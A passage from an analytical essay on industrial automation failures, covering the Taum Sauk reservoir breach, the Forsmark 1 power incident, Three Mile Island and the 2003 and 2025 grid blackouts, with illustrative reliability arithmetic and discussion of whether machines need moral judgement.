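The backup was a pair of probes near the top of the reservoir. Water touching a probe completed an electrical circuit, and in the original design either probe could stop the pumps. The probes worked independently of the pressure readings, so they should have protected against the fault that occurred.

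People weakened the probe shutoff in three steps. After a probe shut down a pump in November 2004, a contractor changed the program so that a probe had to stay wet for 60 seconds before it could trip a pump. In February 2005 he changed it again so that both probes had to be wet. At some point somebody also raised the probes by about a foot and a half. Hendron and colleagues found no record of when or why, though one internal e-mail mentions avoiding "nuisance trips" from waves.

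Of these changes, raising the probes was the one that let the reservoir overflow. The lower probe ended up five inches above the lowest point of the wall, and the upper one eight inches above it. With one pump running, the water rose a foot in about 15 minutes, so it would have been spilling for at least six minutes before it reached even the lower probe. It apparently never reached the upper one, or didn't stay there long enough to stop the pumps. If the probes had stayed at their original height, the other two changes would have been harmless that morning. The water would have reached the upper probe at 1,596.2 feet and risen another three quarters of an inch during the 60-second wait. The pumps would then have stopped with almost nine inches of wall to spare.

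Requiring both probes to respond was still a bad idea. Suppose, with invented figures, that each probe independently fails to respond once in a hundred times. If either probe can stop the pumps, the protection fails only when both probes fail, which happens once in 10,000 times. If both must respond, it fails when either probe fails, about twice in a hundred times. The change made false stops rarer, but with these figures it would make missed stops about 200 times as common. FERC thought a 10-second delay would have prevented false stops caused by waves, since a wave is unlikely to keep a probe wet for more than a few seconds.

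The second pump's program had another error. It looked up the probe signal under a misspelt name, so it could never have received the signal. This made no difference on 14 December, because that pump had stopped more than half an hour earlier.

### A level and a limit

The controller's process model consisted of a water level and a limit. The limit had to account for everything else, including the height of the wall, the strength of the bank, the valley below and the people in it. This is sound in principle, because engineers can work out the safe water level in advance and the controller needs only that number. But someone then has to keep the limit up to date, and the program had no way to adjust it when the wall sank.

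To predict where the bank would fail, the controller would have needed a fuller model, with more information about the rock than most of the people who ran the plant had. Cabin Creek, a similar reservoir in Colorado that also had no spillway, once overflowed from too much pumping and survived. Hendron and colleagues attribute its survival largely to its clean, compacted rock and gentler slope. The bank at Taum Sauk was steep and contained as much as 45% sand and finer material. It gave way where only two or three inches of water were running over the wall, while a stretch under eight inches held.

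An accurate water-level reading alone would have prevented the accident, because the existing rule would then have stopped the pump with three feet to spare. Giving the controller information about the family living below would not have helped, because its designers had already set the limit to keep the water in.

### Checks that need no understanding

The plant already recorded enough data to show that the level reading was wrong. FERC used data from ordinary nights in July 2005 to work out how fast the reservoir filled. With both pumps running, the water rose a foot in about 5.5 minutes when the level was low and in at most 8 minutes when the reservoir was nearly full. On 11 December, both pumps ran for 20 minutes while the indicated level rose by 0.17 feet, when it should have risen by nearly three feet. Late on 13 December, the reading fell by at least a foot and a half with both pumps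 running. The system stored and displayed these figures, but nobody had programmed it to sound an alarm when the rate of change was implausible.

A rule for this could be very crude. For example, the controller could stop the pumps and call someone if both had run for 20 minutes and the level had gained less than two feet. On the slowest of FERC's ordinary nights the gain would have been two and a half feet. The rule would have caught the fault on 11 December, three days before the breach, and again on the 13th. (FERC's sample was only six days, so there might have been more false alarms than this suggests.)

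The controller could also have kept a running total of the water in the reservoir, as FERC did afterwards. FERC started from 1,818 acre-feet on the evening of the 13th and added 2,548 acre-feet of pumping, which brought the water to the lowest point of the wall at 4:55. Errors in the starting level or the pump data carry through to such a total. For the week before the breach, AmerenUE's two methods of estimating the volume pumped each day differed by 18 to 114 acre-feet. Over the reservoir's 55 acres, the larger figure is about two feet of water. The sensor error of four feet amounts to 220 acre-feet, so the check could have caught it, but not an error of one foot.

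A third check was available at the bottom of the mountain, where another gauge measured the pressure in the pipe leading to the pumps. When the pumps were idle, this pressure also indicated the water level in the upper reservoir. At 5:50 on the morning of 13 December, nearly a day before the breach, the reservoir sensors read 1,591.7 feet and the lower gauge read 1,595.9. An hour and a half later, after the plant had drawn the water down by ten feet, the readings were still 4.2 feet apart. The lower gauge was less precise, and the gap between its readings and those of the reservoir sensors varied with water temperature and was widest in August, so an alarm triggered by the size of the gap could have sounded all summer. An alarm triggered by sudden changes in the gap would have been better, because AmerenUE's graphs show jumps on 2 and 13 December.

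Comparing the reservoir sensors with each other was less useful. It had exposed one bad sensor in September, which staff removed from the average, but the remaining two were in the same pipe and rose together, so their readings could agree and both be wrong. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several devices that were meant to fail independently. Two such sensors protect against a displaced pipe no better than one, and reliance on one faulty sensor has also caused aircraft crashes.

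All these checks show only that two numbers disagree, not which is wrong. That would have been enough at Taum Sauk because, although Kletz's reactor had no single safe state, a reservoir that has not yet overflowed can easily be kept safe by stopping the pumps. A false alarm would have left the plant with less electricity to sell the next day.

### What the staff knew

On 25 September 2005, as the remnants of Hurricane Rita passed over, a technician saw waves coming over the reservoir wall. An e-mail afterwards compared them to Niagara Falls. The technician had the operators start generating power to lower the water, and workers later filled the gullies in the bank with 79 tons of gravel. Two days after the storm, on a calm morning, the plant superintendent climbed onto a vehicle to look over the wall and found the water four inches from the top. Staff removed the outlying sensor from the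 average used to measure the water level and added 0.4 feet to the reading.

In the first week of October they found that the pipes had come loose and were bending, and understood that this would make the readings too low. On 7 October they lowered the stopping levels by two feet, in the words of one e-mail, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls". FERC did not learn of any of this until after the breach.

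Two feet was a generous correction for the bow the staff had seen in the pipes. The superintendent had described a bow of at least 5 feet, which by FERC's geometry raises the sensors by less than half a foot. But the error grows roughly with the square of the bow, so a bow of 15 feet raises them by more than three and a half feet. The staff made no allowance for the pipes moving further, although nothing was holding them.

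They also came close to discovering the fault in the backup. According to another e-mail of 7 October, the probes hung seven and four inches below the top of the wall. If the water had been four inches from the top on 27 September, the lower probe should have responded, but it hadn't. This was probably because the wall was not level. The superintendent seems to have been looking at its lowest stretch, where four inches below the top is about 1,596.7 feet. The probes hung where the wall was a foot higher. The e-mail's writer offered to lower the probes, but apparently nobody accepted.

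AmerenUE had a design for stronger supports by 25 October and all the materials by 23 November, but it had trouble booking a diver, and the last schedule put the repair in the spring of 2006. In the meantime, staff compared the reading with the actual level by eye once a week. They had also planned an extra sensor just below the normal stopping level to check the others.

### Management failure or automation failure

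Missouri's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, blamed management. The Southeast Missourian's *PSC Taum Sauk collapse was Ameren management failure* reports that the commission recommended that AmerenUE's parent company, Ameren, put one official in charge of safety at all its power plants. By then Ameren had paid $40 million for the clean-up, according to Courthouse News. FERC let the company start rebuilding the reservoir in August 2007, subject to conditions. Ameren said its own investigation had shown that everyone involved was "well-intentioned". The company had an interest in saying so, but the e-mails support the claim that no one acted with malice.

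The regulator's verdict is hard to dispute. By October the staff knew that the sensors were loose, and they knew the height of the wall's lowest point from a survey the previous year. FERC found no formal procedure for changing the control program, and the only person who tested a change was the one who had made it. The company would not have lost the reservoir if it had fixed the pipes, or kept the water ten feet lower until it could. Describing the failure as one of management places responsibility on people, who can bear it, and explains why a known fault lasted ten weeks and why the backup hung too high for the water to reach.

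To explain how some loose fasteners led to a flood, one has to look at the control loop. The program and the operators depended on the same few sensors and had no other way to tell how high the water was. This explanation also applies to well-run plants, where a fastener can still break the day after an inspection.

With better managers and the same automation, the accident very probably would not have happened, because somebody would have repaired the pipes in October. It is less clear that better automation would have prevented it under the same managers. People at the plant had dealt with false trips by making the probes harder to set off, and they might have treated a new alarm the same way. Management therefore seems to be the deeper cause of this accident.

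The automation contributed to the failure, but a human operator in its place would not necessarily have done better. A human operator did stop the last pump, but too late, because the water level reading was false. A person on the mountain would have had a better chance, but the plant was staffed only from 7:00 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. Even an eyewitness might have been too slow. In September, about half an hour may have passed between the technician seeing the water and the generators starting. In December, the wall lasted about 20 minutes after the water reached the top by FERC's estimate, and Hendron and colleagues' reading of the level record suggests less than 10.

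Moral understanding may have mattered among the managers, though it played no part in the controller. The e-mail about not pumping over the walls shows that the managers had the right purpose. Their emergency plan listed the park superintendent among the first people to call. Someone who kept the superintendent's house in mind while waiting for the diver might have decided that a two-foot correction to a loose sensor wasn't good enough.

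A spillway would have helped, however one describes the failure. Hendron and colleagues note that some pumped-storage reservoirs have one large enough to carry the full flow of the pumps. Excess water then drains through a channel built for it, even if the sensors are wrong or repairs are delayed.

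## Forsmark, where protective devices cut off a nuclear plant's emergency power

Shutting down a nuclear reactor isn't enough to make it safe, unlike stopping the pumps at Taum Sauk, because radioactive fission products keep giving off heat. The Swiss Federal Nuclear Safety Commission's *Zum Zwischenfall vom 25. Juli 2006 im Kernkraftwerk Forsmark 1 (Schweden)* (2007) puts this decay heat at about 7% of the reactor's thermal power immediately after shutdown and 1.5% an hour later. For a reactor the size of Forsmark 1, on the Swedish coast north of Stockholm, that is roughly 200 MW at first and still more than 40 MW after an hour. Water has to carry the heat away, and most of the pumps and instruments used for this need electricity.

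Forsmark 1 could draw electricity from its own two turbine generators, the 400 kV national grid, a 70 kV regional grid, diesel generators and batteries. Its designers had divided the safety equipment into four parallel trains, A to D. Each had its own pumps, diesel generator and battery-backed supply, and each could provide half the cooling needed in the worst emergency, so any two were enough.

On 25 July 2006, with the reactor at full power, a single electrical disturbance disabled emergency power trains A and B. The other two trains kept the core cooled, and no radioactive material escaped.

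### From the switchyard to the diesels

The disturbance began outside the plant at 13:20, when maintenance workers from the grid company opened a disconnector in the 400 kV switchyard while it was carrying current. Unlike a circuit breaker, a disconnector is not built to interrupt current, so an arc formed and short-circuited two of the three phases. A protection system in the switchyard should have isolated the fault within a tenth of a second, but the maintenance work had disabled it.

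The voltage at the plant's generators fell to about 60% of normal. After 0.3 seconds the plant disconnected itself from the national grid. The generators' voltage regulators had been compensating for the short circuit, so the voltage overshot to about 120% when the short circuit was suddenly gone. The surge passed through the plant's transformers into all four trains.

Each train had an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, for its instruments and controls. A rectifier turns alternating current into direct current and keeps a battery charged, and an inverter turns the direct current back. If the incoming power fails, the battery feeds the inverter. In trains A and B, both the rectifier and the inverter switched themselves off. The batteries were still charged, but without the inverters they could not power the instruments that ran on alternating current.

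The timeline in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems and Grid Interaction* (2009) runs as follows, with some control-room details from KSU (2007), the training company that Sweden's nuclear operators own:

| Time after the short circuit | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The plant disconnects from the 400 kV grid and begins to reduce reactor power |
| 2 seconds | The rectifiers and inverters in trains A and B switch off |
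| 5 seconds | The first turbine trips on low oil pressure |
| 24 seconds | Diesels A and C start, but only C connects to its train |
| 33 seconds | The second turbine trips |
| 35 seconds | Instruments in both A and B have lost power, and the reactor shuts down completely |
| 37 seconds | Diesels B and D start, but only D connects |
| 43 seconds | The 70 kV grid is now supplying all the plant's ordinary circuits |
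| 22 minutes | Operators restore power to trains A and B by hand |
| 45 minutes | The shift manager confirms that the reactor is shut down and stable |

Diesels A and B failed to connect because their speed sensors needed power from the same trains the diesels were supposed to supply. The controls connect a diesel generator only after confirming that it is turning at the right speed, and the sensors drew their power from the UPS units that had just switched off. The diesels ran, but the controls had no speed reading and eventually aborted the start because it was taking too long.

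As the turbines slowed, a relay should have detected the falling frequency at 47.5 Hz and switched the plant to the working 70 kV grid, so that the safety circuits would not need the diesels. But in 2005 the plant had installed new relays that worked only if the three phases were connected in the right order. The installers followed incorrect markings, and nobody checked the order electrically. By the time the switch happened, the safety circuits had already disconnected to be powered by their diesels. A gas turbine that backed up the 70 kV grid also failed to start, because a processor had failed. According to the Swiss commission, nobody had carried out a planned test of the gas turbine's automatic start since it was built.

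So trains A and B stood without most of their power for 22 minutes, while the plant's ordinary circuits had plenty. Only open breakers separated them. (Accounts differ on what the operators then connected. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes outside power, KSU says it was the two diesels, and the European Nuclear Society mentions both.)

### An inverter that protected itself

Switching off protects inverters, since too high a voltage can destroy power electronics. KSU reports that the supplier tested the overvoltage protection after the incident and found that it worked as expected for voltages between 85 and 110% of normal, but the surge at Forsmark exceeded that range.

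The plant's original equipment would probably have withstood the surge. Until 1993 each train had a motor-generator set, in which an electric motor turned a generator. The rotating parts are so heavy that a brief surge hardly changes their speed, so the surge doesn't reach the instruments. These sets need regular maintenance, and the plant replaced them with solid-state units without properly considering how a voltage surge would affect the new equipment.

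Like the level controller at Taum Sauk, the inverter's protection acted by comparing a single reading with a limit. The reading was correct, but the inverter had no information about the reactor, the charged battery beside it, or the other three trains hit by the same surge. Switching off would have been the right response in an office, which can do without power for an afternoon.

Changing only the order in which the devices tripped would have protected both the electronics and the reactor. The surge came in through the rectifiers, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that the inverters were set to trip at a lower voltage than the supply to the rectifiers. If the rectifier side had tripped first, it would have blocked the surge, and the inverters could have kept running on battery power.

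Plants need protective devices because a short circuit in one pump motor, if not isolated, may cut power to every other motor on the same circuit and may start a fire. But the devices can also operate when they shouldn't. The agency cites estimates that a protective relay trips for no reason about once in a million hours, while a high-voltage transformer develops a fault about twice in a million hours. Changing the settings trades one risk for the other. A diesel generator's protection can be set to act on a current imbalance of 5% of the rated current, which makes false trips more likely, or 50%, which makes it less sensitive to real faults.

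A draft German rule, revised because of Forsmark, deals with the conflict more directly. When the safety system requires a piece of equipment, the equipment's own protection should generally not shut it down, unless the resulting damage would endanger the plant more than losing the equipment would. On this principle, it is better for a pump to cool the core for an hour and then burn out than to switch itself off undamaged.

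The rule supplies what was missing at Forsmark. A correct measurement made no difference, and factual understanding might not have been enough either. An inverter that knew all about the reactor but had no purpose except to preserve itself would still have switched off. KSU notes that the plant had used the trip settings its supplier recommended, and it is natural for a supplier to want its product to survive. Somebody had to decide that the reactor mattered more than the inverter. That is a judgement about what is important, and an easy one, but the inverter didn't have to make it. People could make it in advance and build it into the settings. (Protective disconnections have also spread across whole power grids, where it is harder to say whose equipment should take the risk.)

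### Four trains and one surge

Designers provide several trains because they expect some to fail. They usually assume one failure and check that the plant can cope. Forsmark's designers had therefore not considered that two battery-backed supplies might fail together. SKI and SSI's *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), a joint report by Sweden's nuclear safety and radiation protection authorities, describes the event as a common-cause failure that the plant's safety analysis had not foreseen.

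Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of four trains fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail together is

$$0.01^4 = 0.00000001$$

or once in 100 million. Now suppose that 5% of failures have a cause that disables every train at once. With $n$ trains, the chance of losing them all is approximately

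$$P = 0.05 \times 0.01 + (0.95 \times 0.01)^n$$

The first term is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, however many trains there are. With four trains the second term is negligible, so the plant loses all four about once in 2,000 times, which is 50,000 times as often as it would if the trains failed independently.

By the same formula, adding more trains reduces the risk only slightly. The chance of losing every train is about 1 in 1,700 with two trains and about 1 in 2,000 with four, so doubling the equipment reduces the risk by roughly 15%. With four trains, reducing the share of failures that are common to all trains from 5% to 1% would cut the risk by 80%.

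A figure such as 5% is an average over many occasions, most of them without a surge, and the odds are far worse during one. The Nuclear Energy Agency attributes the survival of trains C and D to "pure chance", because small random variations in the protective settings happened to keep them working. KSU suspects small differences in the circuits. KTH, Stockholm's technical university, found in its *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006), written for the plant, that the supplier's report did not fully explain why two of the four units had failed.

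If a surge of that size had an even chance of tripping each unit (another invented figure), it would trip all four one time in 16. It would trip at least three 5 times in 16, leaving the plant with less than its full emergency cooling capacity. These odds treat each unit's outcome as independent, but the surge put all four at risk at the same moment.

In May 2008, a fault in the system that controls generator voltage at Olkiluoto 1, in Finland, produced a larger surge of 150%. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems* (2013) argues that redundancy (having several trains) and diversity (building them differently) cannot make up for a design basis that leaves out an event the equipment has to survive.

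The agency's argument is clearly right about redundancy but may be too pessimistic about diversity. If Forsmark had kept motor-generator sets in two trains and put solid-state units in the other two, it would very probably have kept two trains running without relying on chance. Its designers would have needed only to suspect that one kind of equipment might have a weakness the other lacked, without predicting the surge. The argument does hold when neither kind of equipment was designed for the event.

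Designers had some excuse for overlooking surges. The agency found that American, international and German standards commonly took 120% of normal voltage as the upper limit. Under one American standard, an alarm was generally adequate for overvoltage, on the assumption that overvoltage would only shorten the life of components gradually. But two American plants, Sequoyah and North Anna, had recorded surges of 120% in 1993, the year Forsmark replaced its motor-generator sets.

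### How close it came

The event was rated level 2 on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. According to the event report published by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, the rating would have been level 1 because core cooling was more than adequate, but the common-cause failure justified raising it. KSU counts six level 2 events in Sweden since 1991.

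AFP's *Swedish Nuclear Shut Down Most Serious Ever* (2006) reports a graver view from Björn Karlsson, who chaired a safety body that advised the regulator SKI. He considered this the country's worst nuclear incident because two of four independent safety systems had failed. According to a less alarming joint assessment by the plant and SKI, which KSU published, if all four trains had lost power, the operators could still have restored it by hand from the plant's ordinary circuits, with a good margin before any damage to the core. If no diesel had connected and the 70 kV grid had also been dead, they would have had 40 to 60 minutes to find another supply, and some fuel might have been damaged. A meltdown would have become very probable if all four trains had been without power and nobody had begun to correct this within eight hours.

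These views are compatible. The core was never close to melting, but all four layers that were supposed to keep it from melting had the same weakness, which nobody knew about. The assessment's good margins also depended on the 70 kV grid and on operators who could work out what had happened.

According to Nord Pool (2006), the Nordic electricity exchange, SKI would not let the reactor restart until the battery-backed supplies could withstand larger surges, the power supply from the diesels was secure, and the control-room displays would keep working if power was lost. Forsmark 1 restarted at the end of September. SKI also found that the company had not followed its own management system when it made and tested technical changes, and placed the whole site under special supervision.

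### What a dead instrument should mean

The loss of trains A and B also affected the automatic safety logic, which acts when at least two of four instrument channels signal that action is needed. A single failed instrument therefore can't trigger the logic or block it. But at Forsmark the instruments in two trains lost power together, and the logic treated their zero outputs as two signals to act.

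This was a good way to treat missing data for shutting down the reactor, but a bad one for the relief valves. The same logic opened the valves, and more steam escaped from the reactor than was necessary to remove the decay heat. The emergency feedwater pumps in trains C and D could not fully replace the lost water while the pressure was high. The water fell to 1.9 metres above the top of the core before the pressure was low enough for larger pumps to refill the reactor.

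The Nuclear Energy Agency recommends that a loss of power shut the reactor down but leave a relief valve as it is, because opening the valve unnecessarily loses coolant. An alarm with a separate power supply should then alert the operators to the failure of the valve's automatic control. American engineers found a similar problem in 1992, during an outage at the Millstone 2 plant, where the loss of a single power train would satisfy the two-out-of-four logic. The American regulator warned plants in its own country, but the Nuclear Energy Agency was not sure that other countries had taken comparable action.

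In March 2008, safety systems at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia treated missing data the same way, but nobody was hurt. As Brian Krebs reported in the Washington Post that June, an engineer updated the software of a computer on the plant's business network. When the computer restarted, it reset data in a control system. The safety systems responded to the missing data as they would to a drop in the cooling water, and shut the reactor down for about two days.

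The response at Hatch was as narrow as the one that stopped the cooling in Kletz's chemical reactor, and it too relied on false information. But at Hatch, the response put the plant in a safe state. Shutting down a nuclear reactor that has plenty of cooling water costs money, while leaving one running when the water is low could destroy the core. The designers could therefore treat doubtful data as a sign of danger without knowing in advance what would make the data doubtful. A correct measurement would have prevented two days of lost production, but safety didn't depend on it. Shutting down is safe only while the equipment that removes the decay heat still has power.

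### When people make it better or worse

The operators at Forsmark had the same dead instruments as the automatic logic but interpreted them better. Several screens had gone blank, and the control room showed no confirmation that half the control rods, which absorb neutrons to stop the chain reaction, had gone in. The operators checked the neutron detectors, saw that the chain reaction had stopped, and concluded that the rods were in place and only the indication was missing. They worked through their emergency procedures, checked that two trains were supplying water, held a short meeting after 20 minutes and then restored the power. The Nuclear Energy Agency credits their training and use of procedures with keeping the event from becoming more serious.

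The operators also had time to think. Swedish plants follow a 30-minute rule, under which automatic systems must handle everything an incident requires in its first half hour. Operators may act sooner but shouldn't need to. The rule addresses part of Wiener's worry that machines act faster than people can respond, because it automates the urgent work. At Forsmark, the automatic systems kept the core cooled with half their equipment while the operators found out what was wrong with the other half.

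In the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, by contrast, an automatic safety system responded correctly. After a fault stopped the normal supply of water to the steam generators, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The pressure kept falling, and within a few minutes the emergency cooling system started automatically and began to pump in the water the reactor needed.

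The operators then throttled the emergency cooling because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor that controls its pressure. They had been trained not to fill this tank completely, so they concluded that the system had too much water. In fact, the reactor was losing coolant, and the level was rising because steam from water boiling in the reactor was pushing more water into the tank. More than two hours passed before somebody closed another valve to stop the leak, and about half the core melted. Little radioactive material escaped, because the containment held. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have remained a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

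This suggests that human judgement isn't always the safer part of a plant. The automatic system understood nothing about the reactor or the leak, but it added water when pressure was low, and low pressure still indicated what its designers had assumed. The operators had far more information and didn't want an accident, but they relied on a level reading that no longer indicated what they had learned it did. They needed to know how much water was in the reactor, and caring more about the people living nearby would not have helped them find out.

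The operators at Three Mile Island were not solely to blame, since other people had designed the misleading light and the training. The automation was also at fault, because the relief valve had stuck. But the accident supports giving automatic safety systems some protection against human interference, for example by requiring operators to confirm the state of the reactor with a second, independent measurement before they reduce emergency cooling. Forbidding operators to override the automatic systems at all would go too far. A ban would have kept the emergency cooling on at Three Mile Island, but at Forsmark it would have stopped anyone from closing relief valves that the logic had opened because its instruments had lost power.

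## The blackouts of 2003 and 2025, where protective disconnections spread

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and did most of its damage within a few minutes. The operators at Forsmark, by contrast, had time to hold a meeting before they restored the power. Wallach and Allen later used the 2003 blackout in their book *Moral Machines* to support their case for machines with moral capacities. Control systems shut down power plants so fast that people had almost no chance to intervene, which suggests that any judgement would have had to come from the machines. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach names power grids, financial networks and weapons as the areas where computers are most likely to harm a number of people.

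Another philosopher, Peter Danielson, objected that a grid is a poor model for a robot. Wallach and Allen could use the example only because they stretched their term "(ro)bot" to cover software as well as physical machines. It is fairly clear who is responsible for a single robot, but much less clear who is responsible for a network of power plants. Danielson also thought that their emphasis on autonomy, meaning independence from direct human oversight, led them to overlook other ways of preventing harm. A lift, for example, is in effect a driverless train on a vertical track, but it never has to choose between hitting one person and five because the shaft keeps people out of its way. A surgical robot can do delicate work because a surgeon controls it throughout.

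Direct human control would not have worked in the last minutes of the blackout, and Danielson accepts that time is critical on a grid. Separation is more promising, and grid engineers already rely on it when they use protective relays to separate a faulty line from the healthy ones. But in 2003 the relays also disconnected lines that had no fault.

### Heavy load that looked like a fault

The blackout cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in eight American states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Some areas had no power for four days. (Blackouts kill people indirectly, for example when medical equipment at home stops or someone runs a generator indoors. Such deaths are scattered and hard to count.)

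The 2003 blackout began in Ohio, where high-voltage lines belonging to the utility FirstEnergy touched untrimmed trees. The company's computers were also failing that afternoon. From 15:05, one line after another short-circuited and disconnected, and the remaining lines had to carry more power.

A short circuit on a line makes the current jump and the voltage drop. The usual relay divides one by the other to get the line's apparent impedance:

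$$Z = \frac{V}{I}$$

A low value indicates a fault, and the relay opens the circuit breakers. Each relay covers three zones. The first covers the nearest 80% of the line, and the relay trips at once for a fault there. The second reaches slightly past the end of the line and has a short delay so that a closer relay can act first. The third reaches well beyond the line and has a delay of one or two seconds, because it is a backup in case other protection fails.

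A zone 3 relay can trip under heavy load when there is no fault, because a very distant fault changes the voltage and current only moderately, and heavy load can do the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a line's normal voltage and current are both 1 and that its zone 3 relay trips when $Z$ falls to 0.5. A distant fault that lowers the voltage to 0.8 and raises the current to 1.6 gives a $Z$ of 0.5. So does a heavy load with a voltage of 0.9 and a current of 1.8. The relay measures both quantities correctly in each case, but it acts only on their ratio, which is the same.

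At 16:05:57, a zone 3 relay disconnected the line from Sammis to Star, the last large route into northern Ohio from the south-east. There was no fault, but the line was carrying more than its emergency rating at a low voltage. The Task Force remarks that the relay "operated as it was designed to do". Over the next five minutes, thirteen other important lines tripped in the same way, each adding to the load on the lines still connected.

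The Task Force is certain that the relays greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout, though they did not start it. Without them, the overloaded lines might have stayed in service for another 20 to 30 minutes, until heat made them sag into something. One smaller Ohio line carried 160 to 180% of its rated load for 20 minutes before it tripped. Operators might have used the extra time to recognize the problem and cut off some customers in Ohio to save the rest. The investigators admit that they may never be able to fully prove their account of such fast events. But many regions had already stopped using zone 3 relays on large lines because heavy load could set them off.

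The relays' measurements were already correct. Like the lock on the reversers at Warsaw, the relay on the Sammis-Star line was set to treat accurate readings as proof of more than they showed. A relay that could detect whether there was a fault would have kept the line in service, at least until it sagged.

### Plants that left when the grid needed them

By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Only 29 tripped in the first few minutes, while lines were failing in Ohio and Michigan. Another 50 tripped as the north-east broke away from the rest of the eastern grid, and 431 more tripped after the region had split into separate islands with too much or too little generation.

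Most of the generators that disconnected had nothing wrong with them. They disconnected because of conditions on the grid, some earlier than they needed to. The Task Force found that some generators were set to trip when the voltage fell to 90% of normal, or even sooner. Low voltage isn't necessarily dangerous to a generator. It can stop the motors that the plant depends on, but the switch that feeds a motor doesn't drop out until around 75%, and the motor itself doesn't stall until about 70%. The investigators therefore saw no reason to set this trip above 80%.

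The plants' settings also interfered with another automatic defence. When demand exceeds generation, the grid's frequency drops below its normal 60 Hz. Across much of the region, equipment starts cutting off blocks of customers at 59.3 Hz and continues in steps until demand matches supply. Generators are supposed to stay connected down to about 57.5 Hz to give these cuts time to work. In 2003, many generators disconnected before or during the cuts, which worsened the shortage. New York alone shed 10,648 MW of demand, but much of the state still lost power.

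The explanation is incomplete because investigators got no useful information about why 40% of the generators that went offline during or after the cascade did so. But the conflict between protecting the plants and protecting the grid is clear. The Task Force wanted protection "tight enough to protect the unit from the grid", yet wide enough to keep it connected as long as possible. It treated this balance as a question of risk, in which customers' needs count as well as the individual plant's. At Forsmark, the same company owned the inverter and the reactor, so it bore the losses either way. On a grid, the owner of a generator pays if it burns out, but disconnecting it too soon mostly harms other people.

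Disconnection also stopped the blackout from spreading further. Once the north-east had separated, the grids to the south and west were mostly unaffected. New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces split off with enough generation to supply most of their customers. Québec was little disturbed because it exchanges power with its neighbours through direct-current links, which do not pass on swings in frequency. This is the sort of separation Danielson had in mind, and it protected millions of people without any machine weighing their interests.

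Nobody could have made such a separation happen on demand, though. The Task Force considered whether a region could cut itself off before a surge arrived. It advised against this because separating could itself destabilize the grid, and because no event that afternoon would have given a clear enough signal in time.

### Ninety seconds in Spain

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off more than 50 million people in mainland Spain and Portugal. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that both countries lost all their electricity demand, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Power took up to 12 hours to return in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by excessive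 voltage.

Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying it raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long lines that carry little load supply reactive power, which tends to raise the voltage, so generators have to absorb the excess.

Spanish rules let solar and wind plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 units when it halves its output, which raises the voltage. A plant that controlled voltage would respond to the rise by absorbing more.

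In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these measures also raised the voltage, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the panel's findings. While the voltage was low during the swings, operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. Operators had to switch these back on by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of total reactor capacity was in use.

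The collapse then went as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to climb, and large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces begin to disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
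| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last connection, a direct-current line to France, shuts down |

Smaller wind and solar units had lost another 208 MW in the first minute. Altogether, more than 2,500 MW of generation was lost in about 78 seconds, roughly a tenth of the demand that Spain later lost. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants reached their limits. Rooftop solar panels also tripped on high voltage. Their owners then drew power from the grid instead, reducing the load on some transmission lines, which raised the voltage again.

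The automatic defences worked as designed but could not help. They cut off customers when frequency falls, but the problem was high voltage, and disconnecting customers also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations, extra inertia from spinning generators did not keep Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe, while larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

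### A toy cascade

An invented example shows how one accident can cause such a collapse even when every protective device does what its owner set it to do. Suppose the voltage has risen from its normal level of 1 to 1.095, and ten plants remain connected. The first is set to trip at 1.10, the second at 1.11, and so on up to 1.19. Each plant that disconnects raises the voltage by 0.01. The voltage is below every limit, so the grid could stay like this all day.

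Now an eleventh plant trips by accident, perhaps because of a faulty pump. The voltage goes to 1.105, which is above the first plant's limit. That plant disconnects and the voltage becomes 1.115, above the second plant's limit, and so on. After the accident and $k$ further trips, the voltage and the next plant's limit are

$$V_k = 1.105 + 0.01k \qquad L_{k+1} = 1.10 + 0.01k$$

The voltage is always 0.005 above the next limit, so all ten plants disconnect. Every sensor is correct, and no device trips below its setting.

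With the same accident and equally reliable devices, very small changes would have prevented the cascade or cut it short. If the voltage had started at 1.085, the accident would have raised it to 1.095 and nothing else would have happened. If the first plant's limit had been 1.11 instead of 1.10, the voltage would have stopped at 1.105. Raising only the fifth plant's limit, from 1.14 to 1.15, would have ended the cascade at 1.145, with six of the ten plants still running.

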